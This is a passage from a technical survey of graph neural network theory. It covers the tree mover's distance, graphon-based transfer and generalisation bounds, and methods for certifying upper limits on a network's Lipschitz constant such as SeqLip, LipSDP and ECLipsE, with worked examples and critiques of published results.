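The tree mover's distance (TMD) repeats this step for whole graphs. It takes the trees of all nodes in each of two graphs, pads the smaller graph with blank trees, and pairs the trees so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The TMD is this total, which, unlike W1, is not averaged over probability mass, so every extra node adds to it.

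### Graphs at distance zero

Like the matching distance, TMD is a pseudometric, but it is also zero for some pairs of graphs that no renumbering of the nodes makes identical. One such pair is a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles, with the same features at every node. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all the computation trees of a given depth are identical and TMD is zero at any depth. The matching distance between the two graphs is √8, about 2.83, because even the best renumbering leaves two edges of each graph unmatched.

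A standard graph network gives these two graphs the same output, so a distance designed for such networks can be zero between them. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a fast and long-established check of whether two graphs differ, also fails to distinguish them. The test gives each node a colour based on its features, then repeatedly replaces each colour with a code for the node's own colour and the list of its neighbours' colours. If the colour counts of the two graphs ever differ, the graphs are different. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

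Chuang and Jegelka prove that if the test separates two graphs after L rounds, then their TMD with trees of L + 1 levels is positive, provided that the weights are positive and no node has all-zero features. The second condition is necessary because a neighbour with zero features is indistinguishable from a blank tree, so a node with such a neighbour could be at distance zero from a node without one.

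### The constant of a GIN network

The main theorem concerns the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common design that sums over neighbours. Layer l replaces the features z of node v with

φₗ(z_v + β·(sum of z over the neighbours of v)),

where φₗ is a learned function with Lipschitz constant Kₗ and β is a fixed neighbour weight. After L layers the network adds up the features of all nodes, and a last function φ_{L+1} turns the sum into a score h(G). The theorem states that

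|h(G) − h(G′)| ≤ K₁·K₂·…·K_{L+1} · TMD(G, G′),

where TMD uses trees of L + 1 levels. The first L layers and the sum form the feature extractor f, with C_f at most K₁·…·K_L, and φ_{L+1} is the discriminator g, with C_g = K_{L+1}. As in an ordinary network of stacked layers, the limit is a product over the layers.

The tree weights come from Pascal's triangle. In each layer, a feature either stays at its node or moves to the neighbours. A feature that starts j steps away must move in j of the L layers, and the number of ways to choose those layers is an entry of the triangle. For L = 3 the entries are 1, 3, 3, 1. The weights are β times the ratios of successive entries, 3/1, 3/3 and 1/3, because the weights multiply down the tree and the products of these ratios are 3, 3 and 1.

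The smallest example compares two nodes joined by an edge with two isolated nodes. All features are 1, β is 1, and every φ is the identity, so every K is 1. After one layer, each joined node has the value 1 + 1 = 2 and each isolated node still has the value 1, so the network outputs 4 for the joined pair and 2 for the isolated pair, a gap of 2. In the tree mover's distance, all four roots have feature 1, so pairing them adds nothing. Each joined node also has one child with feature 1, which is paired with a blank tree and adds 1, so the distance is also 2. The theorem's bound is therefore exact here, and no smaller constant would work.

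| Layers | Tree weights, from the root down | Output, edge | Output, isolated nodes | Gap | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1/3 | 16 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

The network's constant is 1 in every row, although the output gap more than doubles with each layer, because the distance also grows with the number of layers. Comparing the constants of a shallow and a deep graph network is therefore a poor way to compare their transfer terms, since W1 between the same two sets of graphs is larger for the deep one. In a graph where every node has four neighbours, three such layers multiply features that are equal across nodes by 5³ = 125.

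TMD also removes the size factor that the matching distance needs for sums. For example, the same one-layer network gives outputs that differ by 100 on 50 separate edges and 100 isolated nodes. The TMD between these two graphs is also 100, but the matching distance is only 10. The ratio of the output gap to the matching distance is therefore 10, and it grows with the number of nodes.

The theorem needs the condition φₗ(0) = 0 for the first L layers, which its statement omits. The proof pads graphs with blank nodes and treats their features as zero in every layer, which is correct only under this condition. A linear map followed by a ReLU satisfies it, but a layer that adds a constant does not. For example, suppose one graph is a single isolated node and the other is two isolated nodes, all with feature 0.1, and the only layer is φ(z) = z + 1, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The TMD is 0.1,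 but the outputs are 1.1 and 2.2, which differ by 1.1.

An appendix extends the theorem to networks that average over neighbours and nodes instead of summing, and replaces the total cost with the average cost after padding. This version can fail when the graphs have different sizes. For example, one node with feature 1 has mean 1, and two isolated nodes with features 1 and −1 have mean 0, so the gap between the means is 1. Padding the first graph with a blank node makes the average cost 0.5, which is smaller than the gap. Without the padding, W1 between the two sets of node features is 1, and the bound holds.

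### Which changes to a graph matter most

TMD also shows which parts of a graph most influence the output. Chuang and Jegelka bound the effect of dropping a node, dropping an edge or changing a node's features. Each bound depends on how often the affected nodes appear in the computation trees of other nodes. With one layer and β = 1, changing a node's features by a distance of 0.1 moves the graph by a TMD of at most 0.2 if the node has one neighbour, and at most 1.1 if it has ten.

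They tested this on MUTAG, a set of small molecules. The gap in output between random pairs of graphs correlated strongly with TMD for networks of several depths. It barely correlated with the Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Leman distance (WWL), an earlier distance that runs simple message passing and then compares the resulting node features. They also plotted bounds on how much small random changes affect the output, and the observed effects stayed below the bounds. These bounds use the largest ratio of output gap to TMD in a sample of graph pairs, not the product of layer constants. That ratio is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the plot does not test the theorem's formula.

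To check that TMD captures something about labels, Chuang and Jegelka also classified graphs with a support vector machine that used only the distances. Its accuracy was 92.2 per cent on MUTAG, where a GIN reached 89.4, and 75.2 per cent on a set of protein graphs, where the GIN reached 76.2. The standard deviations were between 2 and 6 points.

### Computing cost

Unlike the matching distance, TMD can be computed in polynomial time. Each level requires solving small transport problems that match the neighbours of one node to those of another. The last step is a single transport problem over all N nodes, which takes time proportional to N³·log N with an exact solver.

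On graphs with about 30 nodes, one TMD took 0.34 seconds, against 0.11 for WWL. On graphs with about 284 nodes, it took 32.07 seconds, against 7.92 for WWL. Running three processes in parallel lowered the TMD time to 24.44 seconds. Computing W1 between two sets of graphs requires the TMD for every pair. Two sets of 125 graphs have 15,625 pairs, which would take about an hour and a half at 0.34 seconds per pair and almost six days at 32.07.

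### Accuracy drops on rodents and proteins

Chuang and Jegelka then used TMD as the distance inside W1 and tested whether W1 predicts how much accuracy a network loses on another domain. They first used PTC, a set of chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats or female rats. They trained three-layer GINs on one group and tested them on the others. The correlation between W1 and the loss of accuracy was r = 0.712 with TMD and r = 0.489 with WWL.

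Four groups give only 12 pairs of source and target and, because W1 is symmetric, only six different distances. If the 12 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.712 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.23 to 0.91, which includes the result for WWL. Labels can also conflict, since a compound may cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Such conflicts raise ω but leave W1 unchanged.

The second test used PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs. Chuang and Jegelka sorted the graphs by number of nodes into eight groups of 125 and trained on the smallest or the largest group. The correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for those trained on the smallest. Because TMD adds a penalty for every extra node, it grows almost automatically with the difference in size. Comparing TMD with the plain difference in node counts would show how much the trees contribute, but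 the experiment did not include this comparison.

These correlations do not test the transfer bound itself. Chuang and Jegelka quote the bound of Shen and colleagues with risk defined as 0–1 error, the share of wrong answers. But the proof uses the absolute gap between a Lipschitz score and the label, and with 0–1 error the inequality can fail. Suppose every source input is 1, every target input is −1, and the label is always positive. A network that computes the score 0.01·x and predicts its sign is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.01, W1 is 2, and ω is zero because a score that is always positive makes no errors in either domain. The bound would limit the target error to 0.04, but the error is 1.

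The plots also show W1 without the network's constant or ω. They are evidence that a TMD-based W1 ranks shifts by difficulty better than chance, at least on these two datasets.

### Graphons and the cut distance

The tree mover's distance between a graph and one with twice as many nodes is large, which suits networks that sum node features. Networks that average them should instead give similar outputs for a large graph and a smaller sample of it, so researchers analyse these networks using a description of graphs that does not depend on size.

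A graphon is a symmetric function U(s, t) on the unit square with values between 0 and 1, where U(s, t) is the probability of an edge between nodes at positions s and t. If we draw a graph's adjacency matrix as a square picture with a black pixel for every edge, the pixels shrink as the graph grows, and from a distance the picture may settle into shades of grey. The graphon is this limiting picture. Holden and Ruiz (2025), in *A Spectral Framework for Graph Neural Operators*, describe graphons both as limits of sequences of growing graphs and as a way to generate graphs, by drawing n random positions and connecting each pair with the probability U gives. A finite graph is itself a graphon whose picture has only black and white pixels.

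The cut norm of the difference between two pictures is the largest gap in their total blackness over all blocks, where a block is any set of rows combined with any set of columns. The cut distance is the smallest cut norm that any reordering of the nodes can achieve, so it does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

If a coin toss decides every edge in two random graphs, about half of the entries in their adjacency matrices differ, however large the graphs are. Distances that compare edges one by one therefore put the graphs far apart. But about half of the entries in every large block are ones in both matrices, so the cut distance between the graphs shrinks towards zero as they grow. Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, argues that edge-by-edge distances are too strict, because a typical graph network gives nearly the same output for both graphs.

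The cut distance has the opposite weakness for sparse graphs, because it is close to zero between any two of them. Holden and Ruiz give the example of Cora, a citation network with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Only 0.16 per cent of the entries in its adjacency matrix are non-zero, so its cut distance from a graph with no edges is 0.0016. Any two graphs this sparse are at most about 0.003 apart, whatever their structure. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) extends the theory to such graphs with graphops, which represent a graph by its effect on node features.

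### Covering the space of all graphs

Levie adds node features to graphons. A graphon-signal is a graphon together with a function that gives each position a feature value of size at most r. The distance between two graphon-signals is the cut norm for the edges plus a similar norm for the features, with the same reordering applied to the edges and the features.

Levie proves, as a regularity lemma, that every graph with features, however large, lies within a distance ε of a block model. A block model divides the nodes into groups and has a constant edge probability between any two groups. The number of groups needed depends only on ε. As a result, this space is compact, and a finite number κ(ε) of balls of radius ε covers it.

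The networks in Levie's theory divide each node's sum over neighbours by the total number of nodes. If their message and update functions are Lipschitz, the whole network is Lipschitz for the cut norm, with a constant that depends exponentially on the number of layers. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* extends this to the cut distance and to networks that return one output per graph.

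A generalisation bound follows in three steps, which Levie carries out separately for each class.

1. Cover the space with κ(ε) balls. Two graphs in the same ball are at most 2ε apart.
2. If the network and the error together have constant L, their error values differ by at most 2Lε. One training graph in a ball therefore represents the whole ball.
3. With N training graphs, the share that falls in each ball is close to the ball's probability. The remaining mismatch shrinks as N grows and rises with κ(ε).

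The cover here consists of inputs, whereas Bartlett and colleagues cover the family of networks. The bound therefore holds for any number of parameters and any distribution of graphs, as long as the network's Lipschitz constant stays below the chosen limit.

The bound needs a very large number of balls. Levie's formula for this number is κ(ε) = 2^(k²), where k is 2^(2c/ε²) rounded up, for any c above 1 and small enough ε. With c close to 1, ε = 0.5 gives k = 256 and a number of balls with almost 20,000 digits. Reducing the bound's leading factor to 0.5 would take more than 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ training graphs. Levie calls the bound's very slow rate the theory's main limitation.

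*A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) improves the bound so that it grows with the square root of the number of balls instead of the number itself. At ε = 0.5, the bound still requires about 10¹⁹⁷⁰⁰ graphs. A better proof for the same space helps little because the space contains every possible dense graph.

A smaller space would help much more, and Levie proposes looking for one that fits real data. The three steps need only a finite cover and a network that is Lipschitz for the chosen distance, so they also work with TMD if the graphs' size and features are bounded. For example, there are about 12 million different graphs with at most ten nodes and no features. One ball per graph is enough to cover them, and a dataset could plausibly contain that many graphs.

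### How fast a sampled graph approaches its graphon

Transfer between graphs of different sizes depends on how close each graph is to the graphon that produced it. Levie proves that the expected cut distance between any graphon and a random sample of k nodes from it is below 15/√(log k). This bound falls below 1 only when k exceeds about 10⁶⁷.

Holden and Ruiz compare the rates under stronger assumptions. They ask how far the eigenvalues of a sampled graph are from those of the graphon, since the eigenvalues are the points at which a graph filter acts. If the graphon itself is Lipschitz, so that edge probabilities change gradually with position, the error shrinks much faster. A middle case allows jumps between a limited number of smooth pieces. Ignoring constant factors, the rates give these values:

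| Assumption about the graphon | Rate | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (ln n)^(−1/4) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Lipschitz in pieces | (ln n / n)^(1/4) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Lipschitz everywhere | (ln n / n)^(1/2) | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The faster rates also assume that the order of the nodes is known, because shuffling the nodes of a smooth graphon destroys its smoothness. Holden and Ruiz sorted the nodes of real networks by their number of neighbours and fitted a smooth graphon to each network. The fitted graphon had a Lipschitz constant of about 61 for Cora and 59 for PubMed, another citation network, compared with 0.03 for a smooth synthetic example. They found that none of the bounds were tight.

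### Transfer between two graphons

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, apply these ideas to graph foundation models, which are networks trained once on many collections of graphs and then reused on others. They assume that each domain has its own graphon and that every graph is a sample from it. Their bound for two graphs G₁ and G₂ is

output gap ≤ C·(s₁ + m + s₂).

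The domain mismatch m is the distance between the two graphons after the best reordering. The sampling terms s₁ and s₂ are the distances between each graph and its own graphon. They shrink as the graphs grow, but m does not.

The factor C is the product of the network's Lipschitz constant and a constant for the positional encodings, and it is slightly larger for networks that also pass messages along edges. Positional encodings are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, here taken from the first k eigenvectors. The constant for the encodings grows with √k and with the inverse of the smallest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. The gap matters because, when two eigenvalues nearly coincide, a tiny change in the graph can rotate their eigenvectors completely.

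The theorem assumes dense graphs without node features, Lipschitz graphons for the sampling rates, clear gaps between the eigenvalues and a Lipschitz network. It bounds how much the output can change, but not the risk, because it does not involve labels.

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic graphs from eight graphons, where the task was to identify which graphon a graph came from. Every training set had 100,000 nodes in total, which they shifted in steps from small graphs to large ones. The test graphs had between 128 and 2,048 nodes, and the largest size did not occur in training. As the share of large graphs rose, the distance between training and test encodings fell steadily, but the test error fell at first and then rose again. The error on the largest graphs quickly dropped to almost zero, while the networks got worse on small graphs because they saw too few in training.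 The same pattern appeared with two types of network, so a smaller distance between domains did not reliably mean a smaller error.

In a second test, Zhu and colleagues altered the graphons behind half of the test graphs. Accuracy on the unaltered half hardly changed, while the error on the altered half rose sharply even for the smallest alteration. This agrees with the role of m in the bound. A third test varied the number of eigenvectors, k. Intermediate values worked best, which fits the idea that more eigenvectors carry more information but are less stable. The theory also predicts that encodings based on the whole space spanned by the eigenvectors are more stable, but the experiment did not clearly show this. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training part of the encoding and using graphs without the required pattern of eigenvalues.

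They also derived a training recipe from the bound. It estimates a graphon for each class and adds a few larger synthetic graphs sampled from it. On three real datasets with five settings each, the recipe lowered the test error in 5 of the 15 cases, raised it in 7 and left it unchanged in 3. The best result was on COLLAB, where adding 1 per cent synthetic graphs lowered the error from 43.8 to 40.7 per cent. On the two datasets with two classes, the errors were between 41 and 54 per cent, close to random guessing, so those results are weak evidence about transfer.

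### A bound for shifts in a random-graph model

Wan, Mu and Kaski (2026) do bound the risk, in *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS*. They also treat graphs as samples, but each class in each domain has its own random-graph model. The model draws a hidden position for every node from a distribution P, and functions of these positions determine the edge weights and node features. A domain shift is a change in P or in the edge function.

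They start from target risk ≤ source risk + (norm of the loss)·W1, which is close to the bound of Redko and colleagues, but they estimate the norm instead of assuming it is at most 1. They also replace W1 between graphs with the distance between the hidden distributions P. The penalty for the shift becomes a product of three factors.

- The first is the square root of a term proportional to the largest Wasserstein distance between the hidden distributions of any class. Halving that distance lowers the penalty by only 29 per cent.
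- The second is √(C/λ_r), where C is the number of classes and λ_r is the smallest eigenvalue kept in a description of the family of networks. A family that needs many small eigenvalues gets a large penalty.
- The third covers the size of the graphs and the stability of the layers. It falls as graphs grow, and it contains a product over the layers, in which instability in early layers can become magnified.

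The first factor also contains C, so the penalty grows like C^1.5 and is about 11 times as large for ten classes as for two.

The bound has no ω because Wan and colleagues assume that the true labelling function is the same in both domains and belongs to the family of networks they study. They also assume that finitely many eigenvalues describe this family, that the message and update functions are Lipschitz, and that the classifier's output has length at most 1. These assumptions rule out the conflicting labels that made matched features fail in the example of Zhao and colleagues.

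Wan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative predictions, not a numerical estimate of the error. They tested the factors one at a time. In simulations, the target loss fell as the graphs grew. On real data, a penalty that varies by layer, derived from the product over the layers, worked better than a uniform penalty on all weights. These tests support the direction of each effect but do not check the size of the bound.

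### Predictors that depend on graph size

All these bounds assume that one fixed function processes small and large graphs alike. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (Wang, Luo and Wang, 2026) studies networks that break this assumption. A looped graph network applies the same layer repeatedly, and more often on larger graphs, so that information can travel further. One of the paper's designs adds a small controller that runs between the repetitions and takes the number of nodes as an input.

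For such networks they bound the change in error between graphs with n and N nodes by

Λ·W1 + χ.

Here W1 compares the neighbourhoods of nodes in the two sets of graphs, and Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the error as a function of the neighbourhood. The term χ is the largest change in error that can occur when the graph size changes but the neighbourhood stays the same. It is zero if neither the predictor nor the task depends on size. Otherwise it may be large even when W1 is zero.

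For example, in a ring of 200 nodes and a ring of 20,000, the ten-step neighbourhood of every node is a chain of 21 nodes. If the features also have the same distribution, W1 between the neighbourhoods is zero. A network that uses the node count can still give completely different outputs on the two rings, and no limit on Λ prevents this. Treating the node count as part of the input would repair the bound, because W1 would then be positive and the Lipschitz constant would have to cover changes in size as well.

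Λ can also be infinite because Wang and colleagues use squared error. It is finite only if the predictions and targets are bounded.

A predictor that the simple bound does not cover can still work well. Wang and colleagues trained networks to place components on computer chips, using designs of at most 500 components, then adapted them on slightly larger designs and tested them on designs with 2,400 to 2,800. The network with the size-dependent controller had an error of 5.61, compared with 5.30 for a looped network with no such controller and all its weights retrained, and 7.54 for a network with a fixed number of layers. Wang and colleagues retrained only 2.9 per cent of the controller network's weights, so most of what it learned on small designs carried over to designs about five times as large.

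## Certified upper limits on a network's constant

Using the margin bound or a transfer bound requires an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, and sampled slopes give only a lower limit. The product of the layers' constants is a valid upper limit but may be far too high. The methods below are meant to tighten it without losing the guarantee.

### One layer, then the product

For a single linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix M. Power iteration approximates it by multiplying a random vector v by M and then by the transpose Mᵀ (M with rows and columns swapped), rescaling the result to length 1, and repeating. Each round strengthens the direction that M stretches most, so the length of Mv approaches the spectral norm. For example, the matrix that triples lengths along one axis and halves them along the other has spectral norm 3. If v starts halfway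 between the axes, the length of Mv is 2.15 at first and 2.9989 after one round. Convergence is slower if the two largest stretches are nearly equal.

These estimates approach the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a slightly low value. A strict guarantee requires a safety margin or an exact decomposition of the matrix.

A convolution layer f slides a small set of weights across a picture, and its full matrix M is usually too large to write down. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman avoid writing it down. They show that MᵀMx is the gradient of half the squared length of f(x) − f(0), which automatic differentiation computes directly.

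The AutoLip algorithm extends the product rule to any network that automatic differentiation can handle. It goes through the network's operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies each input's limit by the operation's steepest slope with respect to that input, then adds the results to get the operation's own limit. For a plain chain of layers, AutoLip returns the product of the spectral norms. Where two branches are added together, as in a residual network, it adds their limits.

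The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a loose bound, as the absolute value function shows. A network with two ReLUs computes it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, but the true constant is 1 because at most one of the ReLUs is active for any x. Composing d such blocks still computes |x|, so the true constant stays at 1 while the product grows to 2^d, which is above one million for d = 20.

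### Why exact computation is hard

Each linear piece of a ReLU network corresponds to a pattern of on and off neurons that some input produces, so finding the network's Lipschitz constant means finding the steepest piece. A single layer of 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

Virmaux and Scaman prove that deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant is below a given number is NP-hard, even for a network with two linear layers and one layer of ReLUs. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute the constant exactly for every network. Their proof encodes a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, in the weights of such a network, so that each ReLU's on or off state corresponds to one coordinate.

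Jordan and Dimakis show that approximation is hard too. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c above zero, where d is the size of the network's description. The theorem covers networks with one output, with input distance measured as either the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest of them. This is a worst-case result, so the constant may be easier to approximate for trained networks.

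Jordan and Dimakis also give an exact method, LipMIP, which works on a bounded region of inputs. It uses a 0-or-1 variable to record whether each ReLU is active, and expresses the network's gradient through linear inequalities in these variables. A standard mixed-integer programming solver finds the largest gradient norm. The solver may take exponential time, but if it stops early, the upper limit it has reached is still valid. They do not expect LipMIP to work for the largest image classifiers, and use it on small networks to measure the error of other methods.

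### Searching one activation layer at a time

SeqLip, also by Virmaux and Scaman, still uses switches but makes the search smaller. It lets each activation have any slope between 0 and 1, even if no input produces that combination of slopes. It then cuts the chain of matrices into pieces with one activation layer each by splitting every inner matrix into two factors, one for each neighbouring piece. SeqLip finds the worst switch pattern for each piece separately and multiplies the results. For a layer of 20 neurons, this means trying about a million patterns.

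The improvement over AutoLip comes from accounting for how the directions of neighbouring layers align. If each layer has one dominant direction, unrelated to those of its neighbours, each activation layer lowers the limit by a factor of about π. Ten layers would then lower it by a factor of nearly 30,000. The gain in trained networks was much smaller. Virmaux and Scaman trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, which are small enough to find the steepest slope by a fine grid search.

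| Layers | AutoLip | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For AlexNet, AutoLip gave 3.62 × 10⁷ and SeqLip gave 5.45 × 10⁶. The SeqLip figure is not a certified limit, because AlexNet's layers are so wide that Virmaux and Scaman could not try every pattern. They used a gradient search, which may miss the worst pattern, and kept only the 200 largest singular values (stretching factors) of each layer. On layers small enough to check, the gradient search was within 1 per cent of the right answer. Even with K = 5.45 × 10⁶, the transfer term 2·K·W1 is below 1 only if W1 is below about 10⁻⁷.

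### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search over switches with a convex optimisation problem. Their method, LipSDP, compares two arbitrary inputs.

1. For each neuron, let u be the change in what enters the activation function and v the change in what leaves it. A ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and u, which is equivalent to v·(u − v) ≥ 0. Any activation with limited slopes satisfies a similar quadratic inequality.
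2. Multiply each neuron's inequality by a weight of zero or more and add them up. The sum is also at least zero.
3. The network has a constant of at most √ρ if ρ times the squared change in the input is never smaller than the squared change in the output. Subtract the squared output change and the weighted sum from ρ times the squared input change. If the remainder is never negative, √ρ is a valid limit.
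4. The remainder is a quadratic function of all the changes, so a symmetric matrix describes it. It is never negative exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The entries of the matrix depend linearly on ρ and the weights, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard software solves to its global optimum.

The absolute value is simple enough to do by hand. Let u be the change in x, and let a and b be the changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs, whose inputs change by u and −u. With ρ = 1 and a weight of 2 for both neurons, the calculation is

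u² − (a + b)² = 2·a·(u − a) + 2·b·(−u − b) + (u − a + b)².

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the neurons' inequalities, and the last is a square, so the right side cannot be negative. The output a + b therefore changes by at most as much as x, and LipSDP finds the exact constant, 1.

Changing one sign gives the identity function, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose constant is also 1. LipSDP returns 2, because its inequalities allow both ReLUs to have slope 1 at once, although x and −x are never both positive. SeqLip overestimates the constant for the same reason. The table gives the limits for d blocks in a row, and its last line is for a fast variant of a layer-by-layer method explained below.

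| Method | Absolute value, d blocks | Identity, d blocks |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2^d | 2^d |
| SeqLip | 1 | 2^d |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 1 | 2^d |
| Layer by layer, closed form | 2^(d/2) | 2^d |

### Variants and cost of LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues propose three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, which is faster and less accurate. LipSDP-Network adds inequalities for pairs of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate, but its result is not guaranteed to be an upper limit.

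LipSDP-Network wrongly assumes that the difference between two neurons' output changes has the same sign as the difference between their input changes and is no larger. If one ReLU's input rises from −1 to 0 and another's from 0 to 0.5, the input changes are 1 and 0.5 but the output changes are 0 and 0.5, so the difference changes sign. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample for a whole network, which approximates a cosine and has a true constant of about 1. For this network, the programme accepts upper limits arbitrarily close to zero. The other two versions do not use this inequality and remain valid.

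LipSDP's running time grows quickly with the size of the network. On a nine-core machine, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, certify a limit for each piece and multiply the limits. They certified a network of 500 layers of 100 neurons, 50,000 in all, in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. But multiplying the limits brings back some of the slack of the product rule. If every join between the 100 pieces made the limit 10 per cent too high, the total would be more than 12,000 times too high.

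On networks with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper limits than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that these limits almost equal the true constants because they are close to a lower limit, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This comparison is unreliable for ReLU networks, because that norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the identity written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a true constant of 1, but the norm is 2.

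A tighter limit on the activation function's slope improves every method. Fazlyab and colleagues allow the sigmoid slopes up to 1, although its maximum slope is 1/4, so each sigmoid layer makes the certified limit four times too high. Luo and colleagues corrected that value and also lowered the constant of the softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, from 1 to 1/2. This halves the certified limit for a classifier that ends in a softmax.

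### ECLipsE: one layer after another

In LipSDP's large matrix, each layer's entries interact only with those of adjacent layers. *ECLipsE* (Xu, 2024) uses this structure to replace one large problem with a sequence of small ones, and reports speed-ups of up to several thousand times for deep networks.

ECLipsE processes the layers in order and summarises the contribution of the earlier layers in a messenger matrix, which has one row and one column per neuron. At each layer, it chooses a weight for each neuron by solving a small semidefinite programme that involves only this matrix and the weights of two neighbouring layers, then updates the matrix. The last messenger matrix and the last layer's weights give the upper limit.

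Splitting the matrix condition in this way gives an equivalent condition, but choosing the weights one layer at a time can make the upper limit looser, because the best choice for the next layer may not be the best for the whole network. The limit is still valid, since any non-negative weights that satisfy the condition give a valid upper limit. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, calculates a single weight per layer from a formula, so it needs no semidefinite programme.

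*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) adapts the method to a ball of inputs around a chosen point. Before handling each layer, it calculates the range each neuron's input can take when the network's input is in the ball. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive over the whole ball and slope 0 if its input stays negative. The next small problem uses these narrower slope limits. For the identity written with two ReLUs, a ball from x = 1 to x = 3 fixes both slopes, and the limit drops from 2 to the correct value of 1.

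The comparison used randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, and ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The smaller network in the table uses ReLUs, and the larger one uses ELUs, which are smoother. The local limits are guaranteed only for inputs within a ball of radius 1.

| Method | 25 layers of 60 neurons | Time | 70 layers of 120 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 106,596 | – | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
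| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 (in pieces) | 1,604 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.6 s |
| Local, most accurate variant | 0.002 | 36 s | 4,764 | 1,431 s |
| Local, closed form | 206 | 0.3 s | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 3.4 s |

LipSDP-Neuron had to process the larger network in pieces of ten layers, with three processes in parallel. Even so, its upper limit was about half of ECLipsE's. Xu and Sivaranjani say that the computation LipSDP needs grows exponentially with depth, but their measurements look more like cubic growth. With 60 neurons per layer, doubling the depth from 10 to 20 layers multiplied LipSDP-Neuron's run time by 7.6. ECLipsE's run time grew roughly in proportion to depth.

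The gain from local information is erratic because it depends on whether the network is flat inside the ball. With 120 neurons per layer, the most accurate local variant gave a limit of about 10⁻⁷ for a 60-layer network and 4,764 for a 70-layer one.

Another test varied the radius of the ball for a single network with 30 layers of 128 neurons each. The product of the network's spectral norms is 3.1 × 10¹⁰. The norm of its Jacobian at the centre of the ball, a lower limit on the local constant, is 0.0015.

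| Radius of the ball | Most accurate variant | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 1/5 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 6.0 × 10⁵ |

In the smallest ball, the limit matches the Jacobian norm to every digit shown, so it is essentially exact there. The limit drops by seven orders of magnitude between 1/5 and 1/25, probably because most switches become fixed, which makes most of the network linear.

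Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so they sometimes return weights that slightly violate the condition a certificate requires. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore check the condition at every layer and use the closed formula if the check fails.

### What size of network these methods can handle

An ordinary laptop can now certify limits for fully connected networks with several thousand neurons. The largest network in Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison has about 8,300 hidden neurons, and ECLipsE certified a limit for it in 13 minutes. The closed formula takes seconds, but its limits are hundreds of times higher. Splitting extends LipSDP to 50,000 neurons but makes its limits looser. The limits at these sizes are still not tight, as the 67,676 in the table shows.

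Fazlyab and colleagues point out that treating a convolutional network as a large fully connected one makes the matrices enormous. The first layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, outputs 802,816 numbers per picture, so its messenger matrix would have about 6 × 10¹¹ entries and fill about 5 terabytes. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. For networks of this size, the product of the layers' constants is still the practical upper limit, and it can be far above the largest slope that sampling finds. In standard transformers, self-attention has no finite global constant to certify.

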